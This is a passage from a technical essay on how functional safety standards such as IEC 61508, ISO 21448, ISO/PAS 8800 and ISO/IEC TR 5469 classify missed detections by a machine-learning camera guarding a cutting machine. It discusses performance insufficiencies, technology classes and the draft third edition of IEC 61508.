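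Her point about design problems is the strongest of the three. Two cameras may each miss one worker in 10,000, and so have the same *p*, when one misses people in scattered situations with nothing obvious in common and the other misses everyone who uses a wheelchair. The second camera has a fault that an engineer can describe and probably reduce, and one group of workers bears all the risk. An overall test result would not reveal this, so developers would have to look for such patterns by other means or calculate a separate *p* for each group, which needs a full set of tests for each.

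Khlaaf's alternative also faces this problem. She concedes that many techniques for conventional software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to trained models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they will learn. Her framework ranks each hazard by combining its severity with its probability, but she leaves how to find that probability to future research.

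## The proposal of a third category for performance limits

Many engineers in the car industry would say that the network had no fault when it missed the kneeling worker. In their view, it runs as its developers built it but is not good enough at detecting people in dark raincoats. They would put the miss in a third category, separate from random hardware failures and systematic failures, for systems that work as designed but are still not safe enough.

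### Functional insufficiencies in road vehicles

The category comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard complements ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. The definition of systematic failure that Khlaaf quotes from ISO 26262 is almost the same as the IEC's, so the car industry started from the same two classes.

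ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from a specification that it assumes to be safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW secured approval for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. It gives potholes as an example of what ISO 26262 leaves out. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, and the analysis will produce no safety requirement about potholes.

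ISO 21448 adds two concepts for such cases. A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The missing pothole rule is an insufficiency of specification, while a radar's inability to tell two nearby objects apart is an insufficiency of performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the limit, such as low sun or an oddly shaped load on a lorry.

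Neither concept requires machine learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) examines a motorway planner that chooses the car's path by solving an optimisation problem every 50 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time without finding a safe path and reports this correctly, the case stays in the SOTIF analysis. If the solver wrongly reports success, the error is a software fault and belongs to functional safety. By the same logic, the hand-written rule "stop if 2*h* + *c* is at least 20" has a performance insufficiency too.

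According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies from faults because the two need different measures. Under ISO 26262, developers should resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations, and developers who had to eliminate them all would never finish. ISO 21448 instead requires a numerical criterion for acceptable risk, and under it developers should keep looking for new triggering conditions after the car is on sale.

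### How ISO/PAS 8800 applies the idea to AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both car standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard.) It defines an AI model as something that generates predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", as quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025). Nolte, Salem and colleagues point out that this definition covers all trained models and some older expert systems, but no program that only applies predefined rules. The two-measurement detector would therefore be an AI model if training had set its weights, but not if a programmer had chosen the same weights by hand.

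Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that they first decide which parts of a system can stay under ISO 26262 and which need the adapted process, then assign safety requirements to the AI system and follow a separate life cycle for it. Its case study is a model that estimates how much charge a battery has left. Because the system has no complex sensors, the study applies ISO/PAS 8800 without ISO 21448.

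Nolte and colleagues reproduce a diagram by Burton and Herd that shows where insufficiencies enter a trained model. An incomplete definition of the inputs and the task leads to an insufficiency of specification, and the model's limits lead to a performance insufficiency. The diagram places the sufficiency of the data between the two. Nolte and colleagues regard only the data and the model as specific to AI, because any system that operates in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs. For example, someone writing detection rules by hand could also fail to account for raincoats.

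Nolte and colleagues and Werling and colleagues both criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for starting too late. It assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. This is a serious gap for self-driving cars. It matters less for the camera over the cutting machine, because the SIL sets a limit for the whole safety function. The developers must still convert that limit on missed approaches into a limit on missed frames.

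### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, works out how an insufficiency leads to harm. He starts from a standard model of dependability in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, and the error becomes a failure if nothing stops it. In his version, an insufficiency of the trained model takes the place of the fault. For the missed worker, the chain might run as follows:

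1. The training pictures include too few people in loose, dark clothing. This is the cause.
2. The network generalises poorly to such clothing. This is the insufficiency.
3. A worker kneels beside the machine in a raincoat, which is the triggering condition, and the network scores him below the threshold. This is the error.
4. No later step compensates for the low score, so the blade keeps turning. This is the failure.

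A bit flip or a coding error in the inference library can also produce a low score. These are faults in the model's execution, which Burton leaves to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

The step from error to failure matters because one wrong frame need not hurt anybody. Burton's example requirement is that a car detect each pedestrian within any sequence of *N* images, where *N* depends on the application. Suppose the camera has five frames in which to notice a worker, and one detection is enough to stop the blade. If the network misses 5% of frames independently, it will miss all five about three times in ten million. But if it misses them because of the raincoat, it may miss all five nearly as often as it misses one. Burton therefore asks developers to measure whether errors are scattered or come in a row, and how they are spread over kinds of input.

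Developers can intervene at two points. Measures at design time reduce the causes and the insufficiencies, while measures in operation keep the remaining errors from becoming failures. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector includes these combinations:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | At design time | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
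| Missed person | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Training on inputs altered to fool the network | Proof that small changes cannot alter the answer |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Overconfident raw scores | Rescaling of the scores | None |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Change in the inputs | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that a measure catches during operation. If the network missed one approach in 10,000 and a thermal sensor caught 99.9% of those, one approach in ten million would still go undetected, which is the camera's SIL 2 limit. The 99.9% must hold for the workers the network misses, and a sensor that does well on average may do badly with them. A thick raincoat, for example, could blur a worker's outline to the camera and also hide body heat from the sensor. Burton therefore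 wants a separate argument for each class of error, and warns that there may be no effective measure for catching missed people during operation.

The model is easier to apply to groups of errors than to a single accident, because developers can rarely trace one miss to a gap in the data. Burton accepts that engineers will have to establish these links partly by judgement and partly from statistical correlations.

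### Salay and colleagues' case for an ordinary failure

Five years earlier, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, had found less need for new concepts. They asked whether machine learning has its own types of fault and ways of failing. Some faults only appear to be specific to machine learning. If a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, the fault is in the software that executes the network. But faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set have no equivalent in conventional programs.

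Salay and colleagues found nothing distinctive about the failures that the new faults cause in trained components. Such a fault can only raise the error rate, so that the component gives a wrong output for some input, and most software failures take the same form. They concluded that the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies to trained components, and that developers mainly need better tools for finding the new faults.

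This is hard to dispute for a single output. A low score for the kneeling worker has the same effect on the relay whether it comes from a bad line of code or a gap in the training data. But an error rate does not show whether the errors come in a row, which determines whether the blade stops in the five-frame example. Burton's point shows that the analysis has to look at more than the error rate, but it does not refute Salay and colleagues, because conventional software can also fail in bursts.

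Salay and colleagues also did not think that developers could use the rest of ISO 26262 unchanged. The standard lists 34 techniques for individual software units, and about 40% of them do not apply to a trained component at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a set of weights. They also proposed different safety requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian. Developers would specify what they can, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use this to filter out false detections. In practice this comes close to a third category, because developers would have different duties for these functions, although the proposal does not rename the failures.

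### The German rule for autonomous systems

The German electrical engineering association VDE has written a rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, that applies to any industry and so could cover a cutting machine as well as a car. Its parts include *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021), which contains the terms and concepts, and *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), which deals with individual technologies.

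Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, described the approach while the rule was still a draft. They treat AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software, because learning replaces coding. Each AI method has a "blueprint", a template for the development process. A developer who follows it obtains an AI component and a confidence value, λ_AI, the measure that Braband and Schäbe found to lack a concise definition. Putzer and Wozniak compare λ_AI to the failure rate of hardware, but they say it must be calculated differently and leave the details to later papers.

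The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, lists uncertain outputs among the problems that the rule addresses. Adler (2022), in *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, a set of slides from a Fraunhofer research institute, describes one way to handle them. During operation, a software "wrapper" around the model estimates the probability that the current output is wrong. It takes into account the model's own limits, the quality of the input (which rain might reduce) and any mismatch between the actual conditions and those the developers assumed. In Adler's example, the wrapper gives one output an uncertainty of 32%, at a confidence level of 95%. For the cutting machine, a wrapper could read a light meter and shut off the power whenever the estimated uncertainty exceeded a limit.

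None of these accounts of the rule mentions a separate class of uncertainty-related failures. They classify technologies rather than failures, so they do not distinguish a network trained on wrongly labelled data from one whose camera is dazzled by the sun. Both would presumably have a worse λ_AI, although they need quite different remedies.

### Four ways to miss the same worker

Suppose four factories each report that the camera failed to stop the blade for a kneeling worker. In every case the score stayed below the threshold, and under IEC 61508 each is a systematic failure unless hardware has degraded. The investigators find a different cause at each factory.

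**Mislabelled training data.** Labellers marked 300 kneeling workers in the training pictures as "no person", against their written instructions. A check of the labels would have revealed the mistake. The mislabelling is a systematic fault in the ordinary sense, even though the training software ran without error. It also fits Burton's chain, as a defect in the data that leads to an insufficiency in the model.

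The training set contains no pictures of raincoats. If the data requirements listed raincoats and the collectors skipped them, that is as clear a mistake as a wrong label. If the requirements did not mention raincoats, the specification was insufficient. That omission could be careless if people come into the factory from the rain every week, or it could be a real gap in knowledge if the garment did not exist when the developers collected the pictures. The pictures and the network could be identical in all these cases, so the classification depends on the documents and on what the developers should have known.

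Glare from low sun on the blade bleaches out part of the picture. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions lens flare as one way the surroundings can distort a sensor's readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts problems by root cause and assigns environmental effects to ISO 21448, as performance limits exposed by outside conditions. Here the limit is in the camera, and retraining cannot recover details that the camera never recorded. If scratches on an old lens scatter the sunlight, however, wear and weather together cause the miss. The same taxonomy has a separate group for such combinations, which includes a cracked lens that lets moisture in, and it allows that a sensor that ages out of calibration may come under either standard.

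A worker in grey overalls kneels on a grey floor, so his pixels hardly differ from the floor's. The labels are correct and the training set contains plenty of grey overalls. Failing to detect him is part of the irreducible error and the clearest example of a performance insufficiency. Even so, the developers chose the sensor and the threshold. If they knew that the camera could not reliably distinguish grey overalls from a grey floor and did not make a contrasting floor a condition of use, the specification is insufficient as well.

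| Origin | Usual category | What would change it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Systematic fault | Little, once someone finds the mistake | Correct the labels and retrain |
| No raincoats | Insufficiency of specification | A data requirement that the collectors ignored | Add pictures and revise the requirements |
| Glare | Performance insufficiency | A worn or damaged lens | Shade the lens; stop the blade when the picture is too bright |
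| Grey on grey | Performance insufficiency | A known limit missing from the conditions of use | Paint the floor; add a different sensor |

ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers. If investigators of the cutting machine applied the same rule, they would look for a fault first and call the failure an insufficiency only if they found none. The wrong labels would count as a fault, because the factory cannot excuse them as a limit of the technology. The raincoat case would remain open, because people can disagree about what a competent developer would have written down.

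### Whether an insufficiency is a fault by another name

One objection is that all these cases are already systematic faults. IEC 61508 counts mistakes in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure, which covers the case of the missing raincoats. Petersen and colleagues put fragile models in the same class. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, divide safety work into systematic issues and issues that engineers model with probabilities. They focus on the systematic issues, and their list of concerns includes inaccurate labels and lack of robustness.

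Werling and colleagues also object to the car industry's terms. Nobody intends a car to overlook a pedestrian, they argue, so it is odd to discuss this under "intended functionality". They say that outside the car industry, a sensor's insufficiency is part of functional safety. Putzer and Wozniak disagree, and read IEC 61508 as covering malfunctions but not intended performance.

The objection succeeds for insufficiencies of specification, which differ from mistakes in the safety requirements mainly in name. Performance insufficiencies are a harder case, because a defender of the third category could argue that a miss within the rate the requirement allows is not a failure. But SIL 2 also allows a shutdown valve to fail in up to one demand in a hundred, and a valve that sticks has still failed, as has a blade that keeps turning.

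The argument works better for faults. A stuck valve usually contains an abnormal condition, such as a corroded stem. A network that meets its performance requirements contains nothing abnormal, yet it will still miss someone eventually. "Insufficiency" is a useful word for what such a network has in place of a fault, and it holds the same position in Burton's chain. Understood this way, insufficiency is a second kind of origin for systematic failures rather than a third class of failures added to the two in IEC 61508.

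Supporters of the category can reply that the name matters less than what developers have to show. Developers have to find a fault, correct it and show that the correction worked. For an insufficiency, they have to show that they have searched for triggering conditions and that the remaining misses are rare enough. Burton expects machine learning, unlike traditional software, to need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate. Developers who merely call the misses systematic can leave them out of the calculation under IEC 61508.

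Werling and colleagues give a simple example of such an argument. A car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

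*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. No sensor has been repaired, and each still misses people. But the estimate depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinded two sensors together in one encounter in 10,000, that alone would add about nine times the failure probability that the formula gives.

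The category can also bring neglected components under review. ISO 26262 grades some car parts "QM" (quality management), meaning they need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that an AI component with this grade can still cause harm through an insufficiency. Developers who looked only for faults could miss this danger.

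These are good reasons for extra duties, but a standard could attach the same duties to systematic failures without creating a new category. Werling and colleagues similarly combined faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications in one framework, and avoided the terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality". They found that running two frameworks side by side duplicates work and can leave problems that nobody is responsible for.

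They accept that separation works for driver assistance. A lane-keeping system could wrench the wheel so hard that no driver could correct it, but a simple limit on steering force, built to the strictest grade of ISO 26262, prevents this. The driver can correct gentler drifts out of the lane, so a rate of one per 1,000 hours might be acceptable under ISO 21448, and road tests can verify that rate. Without a driver to take over, the perception system has to meet strict demands for both faults and performance. The same applies to the camera over the cutting machine, because nobody stands by to stop the blade if the camera misses a worker. Two teams working separately on the camera system's faults and insufficiencies would largely be studying the same network, images and missed detections.

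## What IEC 61508 and its companion documents say about machine learning

IEC 61508 has no separate framework for insufficiencies, so the camera's maker has to work with its general provisions for software. The 2010 edition, which is still in force, contains almost nothing about AI. The main exception is a row in a table of software techniques, and readers can easily mistake that row for a ban on AI.

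### Two rows in Table A.2

Annex A of Part 3 lists techniques for each stage of software development and grades them for each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". Table A.2, which covers software architecture, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its fifth row and "dynamic reconfiguration" in its sixth. The IEC recommends against both at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. Developers may still use either one at the higher levels if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

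The fifth row also covers only the use of AI to correct faults in a running system. The rows near it include fault detection, error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation, which are all ways for running software to cope with a fault. AI for fault correction would be, for example, a program that detects a failed image sensor and works out how to keep the machine running. The camera's network performs the safety function itself, a use the row does not mention. Part 7 also describes the technique as a kind of AI whose rules engineers can derive from the specification and check against it, which they cannot do with the weights of an image network.

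Dynamic reconfiguration originally meant moving a system's functions onto the remaining hardware when a unit fails. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI, extends the term to cover a robot that adjusts its own weights as it learns, and contrasts this with regular updates made through a managed process. On that reading, the sixth row applies to continual learning and not to a camera with frozen weights.

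As written, the fifth row covers only AI used to correct faults. A cautious assessor might still treat it as a ban on trained models, arguing that if the IEC distrusts AI even for correcting faults, it would hardly trust AI with the safety function. That is a reasonable guess about what the drafters would have thought. Even on the narrow reading, the developers' network is still software and has to follow the rest of Part 3, where the rows on traceability, coding standards and static analysis are a bigger obstacle than the fifth row.

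ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. ISO/IEC also note that both rows of Table A.2 are under review for future editions.

### Three classes of technology

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers without imposing requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as an Indian Standard in June 2024. Its central idea is to sort AI by how far existing safety standards can cover it.

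- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: the existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of extra methods that would make up the difference.

A class applies to an element, not a whole product. The camera's inference library is Class I because engineers can review it under Part 3 like any other code. ISO and IEC expect deep learning models to be Class II or Class III.

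ISO/IEC allow developers to treat a trained model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards. The class does not depend on whether a person or a training procedure chose the parameters. The detector that stops the blade when 2*h* + *c* is at least 20 is a good candidate. If *h* and *c* are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are only 121 possible inputs, and an engineer can check them all in an afternoon. Under ISO/PAS 8800, by contrast, the deciding factor is where the weights came from. ISO/IEC's test is more useful to an assessor, who needs to know what she can check. An apparently simple method can also fail this test. ISO/IEC warn that decision trees, despite their reputation for being easy to explain, soon become too complex to understand in real applications.

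The boundary between Class II and Class III is less clear. It depends on which methods exist, so a newly published method can move a model from Class III to Class II. The boundary must also depend on how much risk reduction the application needs, yet the classification table does not mention SILs. Failure-free testing takes 100 times as long for SIL 3 as for SIL 1, so a developer could plausibly call the same network Class II for SIL 1 and Class III for SIL 3.

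### Six usage levels

The second half of the scheme covers what the AI does. ISO/IEC define six usage levels, illustrated here with invented examples from the cutting machine.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A network decides whether to stop the blade |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions | A network reports that the lens is dirty |
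| B1 | A development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that compares the score with the threshold |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test pictures for an engineer to approve |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A scheduling program changes how often people approach the blade |
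| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

Combining the levels with the classes gives the following guidance.

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Use the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Use those concepts plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
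| D | Use existing concepts | Use existing concepts | Use existing concepts |

From A1 to C, the guidance also assumes that all learning takes place during development.

At level D the class makes no difference, because safety depends on the isolation. For example, a network that counts finished parts can be completely opaque, provided that a crash or a wrong count cannot affect the circuit that stops the blade. Engineers can demonstrate this isolation with ordinary methods.

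The other five levels all get the same guidance, so a Class III scheduling program that only sends a few more people past the machine is treated the same as a Class III network that controls the blade. That seems too strict for the scheduler, since engineers could design the safety function for the highest number of approaches it might cause. The levels matter more within Class II, where developers have to work out a suitable set of requirements for each. ISO/IEC say that the effectiveness of the extra methods in this class varies with the application and the level.

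### How a Class II element gets its requirements

For Class II, ISO and IEC divide an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, such as robustness. They then break each property into topics, find methods for each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. Finally, they must fit these criteria into an overall argument that the risk is acceptable by the usual standards, such as being as low as reasonably practicable.

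One of ISO/IEC's examples resembles the camera over the cutting machine. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and a neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate how far away everything is. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. Only the network and its output need the new approach, because existing standards are enough to validate the rest. ISO/IEC place the network at level A1 and in Class II.

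The advantage of this division of labour over the cutting machine's design is that the robot's network estimates distance, which has a measurable right answer at every pixel, whereas the camera's network has to detect people, a task nobody can fully specify. The robot does not have to tell a worker in a raincoat from a stack of boxes, because both are obstacles. Its network may still misjudge the distance to a dark or shiny surface, but testers can check the output with a tape measure.

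ISO/IEC say that to make the network verifiable, its developers have to define a correct output for a given input, choose the range of inputs to test, relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance when to stop testing. They also have to measure performance separately for pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. Measuring sequences would show whether misses occur in consecutive images.

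ISO/IEC take similar care in labelling the data in a second example, a network that processes camera images for a car. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each picture, and a third repeats the work on a random 10%. This procedure would probably have caught the 300 kneeling workers marked "no person", unless the labellers misunderstood their instructions in the same way.

The examples contain no numerical limits, however. ISO/IEC put the robot's network in Class II because developers can find methods for each desired property. Those methods may not bring the rate of missed obstacles below the limit for a particular SIL, and two developers who follow the same procedure could reach different conclusions about whether they do. "Class II" is best understood as a judgement that a safety argument is possible, and the developers still have to make it.

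### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508 row by row and comments on how each technique applies to AI. For most rows, the comment is that the technique applies as before. But the annex is meant for Class I elements, and a deep network usually is not one. Several comments distinguish elements that are the same in every application, such as the inference library, from elements that depend on the application, such as the trained model.

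| Technique | Inference library | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements to software | As for ordinary software | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can define every case |
| Coding standards and restricted languages | Apply | Very difficult |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Applies | Can be more difficult, and reveals less |
| Executing every statement and branch in tests | Applies | Applies to the code that describes the model, but covering the inputs is difficult |
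| Limits on module size | Lines of code | Numbers of nodes, connections or layers |
| Probabilistic testing | Applies | Applies, with a target probability and a specified test set |

The techniques that carry over best to machine learning either treat the software as a black box or manage the development process. Testers can show pictures to a network and count its mistakes without understanding the weights, and developers can keep records, control versions and plan changes much as they do for a program. Techniques that require people to read the design work poorly because the weights are not in a form that people can review. Salay and colleagues found much the same when they examined ISO 26262's techniques for software units.

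Test coverage is an example of a technique that can be applied to machine learning but loses most of its value there. In a conventional program, a test suite that has executed every branch has run every case the programmer thought of. ISO/IEC point out that deep neural networks typically have no branching statements. The code multiplies and adds in the same order for every picture, so a single test picture may execute all of it. The developers could then truthfully report 100% coverage without having tested the network on a picture of a kneeling worker.

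Limits on module size have a similar problem. They help because short code is easier for a reviewer to understand. ISO/IEC suggest limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead, but a network far too small to recognise people may already be too complex for a reviewer to follow. Formal proof works only for parts of an AI application because the whole is too large.

Some of the entries that ISO/IEC mark as applicable are more doubtful than ISO/IEC suggest. Equivalence-class testing divides the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and tests a few members of each. This is reasonable when one line of code handles the entire group, but much weaker for a network that may detect a kneeling worker in one frame and miss him a tenth of a second later. Boundary-value testing is also weaker for networks. Engineers can test a temperature limit of 80 degrees at 79, 80 and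 81, but they do not know where the network's boundary between "person" and "no person" lies in the space of all pictures.

The entry on impact analysis is another example. ISO/IEC consider it applicable and add that developers should plan for events that could force a change, such as anomalies in operation. Such planning is sensible, but nobody can tell in detail which behaviours retraining will alter, which is the problem Morikawa and Matsubara raised. The related requirement to reverify changed modules still makes sense, but the changed module is usually the whole network.

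ISO/IEC's entry on stateless design seems too pessimistic. They call this technique, in which software keeps nothing from one run to the next, inappropriate for AI, but the camera's network is stateless. The entry makes more sense for networks with an internal memory, such as those that follow a person through a video.

### How TR 5469 classifies the failures

TR 5469 classifies technologies and their uses but does not create a new class of failure. It repeats the IEC's definition of "systematic failure" without any exception for AI, and its overview of functional safety keeps the distinction between random hardware faults and systematic faults for all technical measures.

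ISO/IEC's account of the history supports the same conclusion. When engineers built safety functions entirely from hardware, they concentrated on random failures. As software took over more of the work, they paid more attention to systematic failures introduced during design and development. ISO/IEC treat AI as a further step in this shift. They extend the catalogue of measures against systematic failures and expect extra attention to whether a system's systematic capability is sufficient for its operating environment. This approach would make no sense if they considered a network's wrong answers to be random hardware failures, so they imply, without arguing the point, that the missed worker is a systematic failure.

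Later, however, the report says that complex and incompletely defined environments create "a new type of uncertainty" that is "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". A supporter of a third category might see this as a concession.

Uncertainty need not be a separate class of failure, because a failure is an event and uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. If the blade keeps turning after a miss, that event belongs to some class whether or not anybody could have predicted it. The assessor lacks a way to judge how often it will happen in a factory that nobody can fully describe. ISO/IEC's remark is therefore about the limits of assessment, and it is compatible with calling every miss systematic. It also gives an assessor one more reason to doubt that such misses are rare enough to leave out of the calculated failure rate.

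ISO/IEC mention that one possible response is to describe the operating environment statistically, as engineers already do for random hardware failures and for software with a record of use. They call this approach relatively novel. Braband and Schäbe take this approach when they propose counting the network's misses toward the failure budget.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition will bring these classes into IEC 61508 itself, under the name "software technology classes". As of early December 2026, that edition has not been published. The final votes on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and both parts are still listed as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

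The IEC's draft scope for Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software algorithms, and to Class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The current standard does not mention trained networks that ISO/IEC would place in Class II. Under the draft, they would be within scope, provided their developers also follow TS 22440.

The scope does not list Class III. A note states only that the concept of a SIL can apply to the *hardware* that runs software of any of the three classes. A manufacturer could sell a processor with evidence that its random failures are rare enough for SIL 3, and a customer could run a Class III network on it. That evidence would not show whether the network recognises a kneeling worker. Another note in the scope helps prevent readers from treating the processor's SIL as the network's, by stating that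 the standard does not give a final SIL to part of a safety function.

The draft of Part 3, on software, instead lists Class II and Class III together as covered and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, for further details. Read on its own, this text would bring into scope the models for which ISO and the IEC know of no adequate methods.

The difference looks like a drafting error. The 2025 draft of Part 3 puts Class I in one list item and Classes II and III in another, which would be odd if all three were to be treated the same way. Part 1 also cites definitions 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 in Part 4, while Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the 2025 draft of Part 4, definition 3.2.17 concerns checking the output of software tools and is unrelated to AI.

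If the discrepancy remains in the published text, Part 1 should probably prevail. Part 3 applies to software in safety-related systems "within the scope of IEC 61508-1 and IEC 61508-2", so it cannot easily cover software that Part 1 leaves out. A manufacturer with a Class III network might argue that Part 1 omits Class III without excluding it. But the manufacturer would gain little by winning that argument, because it would then have to meet Part 3's requirements for a model that, by definition, lacks suitable methods.

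Apart from clarifying its scope, the new edition adds very little on AI. The IEC's list of changes for Part 1 mentions a clarification of the scope on AI and references to external guidance. The corresponding item in the 2025 draft of Part 3 limits all requirements on the use of AI to such references. Taken literally, that item would require removing the row on AI for fault correction from Table A.2, because the row recommends against a technique, which goes beyond a reference in the scope. The final list of changes for Part 3 does not mention AI.

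Part 3 also gains an annex on "data driven systems". The annex apparently concerns conventional software that engineers adapt to a particular plant by entering data, rather than machine learning, since its headings are about configurable parameters and the role of tools.

### Whether the definition of systematic failure changes

There is no sign that the revision of Part 4 changes the definition of systematic failure. The IEC's 2025 list of changes includes new definitions for software tools, technology classes, diagnostic functions, levels of independence and the selection of techniques, but systematic failure is not on the list. The list also includes "various clarifications", so a small change of wording remains possible. Part 4 reached the final approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to the IEC's project record.

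The drafts of Parts 3 and 4 also keep the IEC's position on probability, so a developer who has met all the requirements may still treat the numerical target as achieved. For a Class II network, those requirements would include those in TS 22440. The numerical claim for the camera would then depend on whether TS 22440 requires developers to measure how often the network misses people.

The draft of Part 4 adds a definition of human error as a discrepancy between what a person did or omitted and what was intended or required. This bears indirectly on the classification because IEC's notes on systematic failure in the 2010 edition give only human errors as examples of causes. The mislabelled training pictures clearly involve human error. But if nobody intended or required pictures of raincoats, leaving them out does not obviously meet the definition, and the resulting miss would be a systematic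 failure without a human error as its cause. That would not contradict the notes, whose examples are not exhaustive. The notes and the new definition do show, however, that the drafters still think of systematic failure as the result of someone's mistake.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which, unlike TR 5469, will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is being written by a joint working group from ISO and IEC's committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. ISO/IEC intend Part 1 to cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Developers are to use it with the applicable functional safety standards, so neither it nor IEC 61508 will be sufficient alone for a Class II network.

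The specification is also unfinished. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the period for votes and comments closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first, it will cover Class II software on a condition that nobody can yet fully meet. Developers could follow a draft, but its requirements might change before publication.

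### The railway amendment

European railway engineers have been more cautious. Their 2023 software standard, EN 50716, lists architectural techniques in its Table A.3. The row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" is not restricted to fault correction, so it cannot be read as narrowly as the row in IEC 61508. For software of the lowest grade, called Basic Integrity, the table makes no recommendation for or against using these techniques.

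In April 2026, CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment meant to correct misunderstandings about AI (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*). The amendment adds no technical requirements. The drafters considered less restrictive rules premature because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage.

The draft's main clarification is that Table A.3 applies to the architecture of functions that run on the railway, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer may therefore use a language model to draft code or suggest test cases without coming under the table's row on AI, although the standard's ordinary rules for tools still apply. Cloud-based tools need special care because a supplier can replace the underlying model at any time. The draft advises developers to record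 the versions of models and data, and to consider keeping local copies so that they can reproduce a result years later.

For trained models inside a safety function, CENELEC separates the parts much as ISO/IEC do. Building the model and writing the training algorithm are conventional software engineering, and both have to meet the standard's requirements for the relevant SIL. So, in all likelihood, does the platform that runs the result. The trained software needs something more, and the draft describes four challenges:

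1. The training data must be complete enough that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice.
2. Testers cannot know what coverage they have achieved, and cannot fill the gaps with static analysis, because the structure of the trained software is not open to analysis.
3. Somebody has to check that the model has learned the correct function, although its chief advantage is that it generalises to cases nobody defined.
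4. Models are open to adversarial attacks and do not capture causes.

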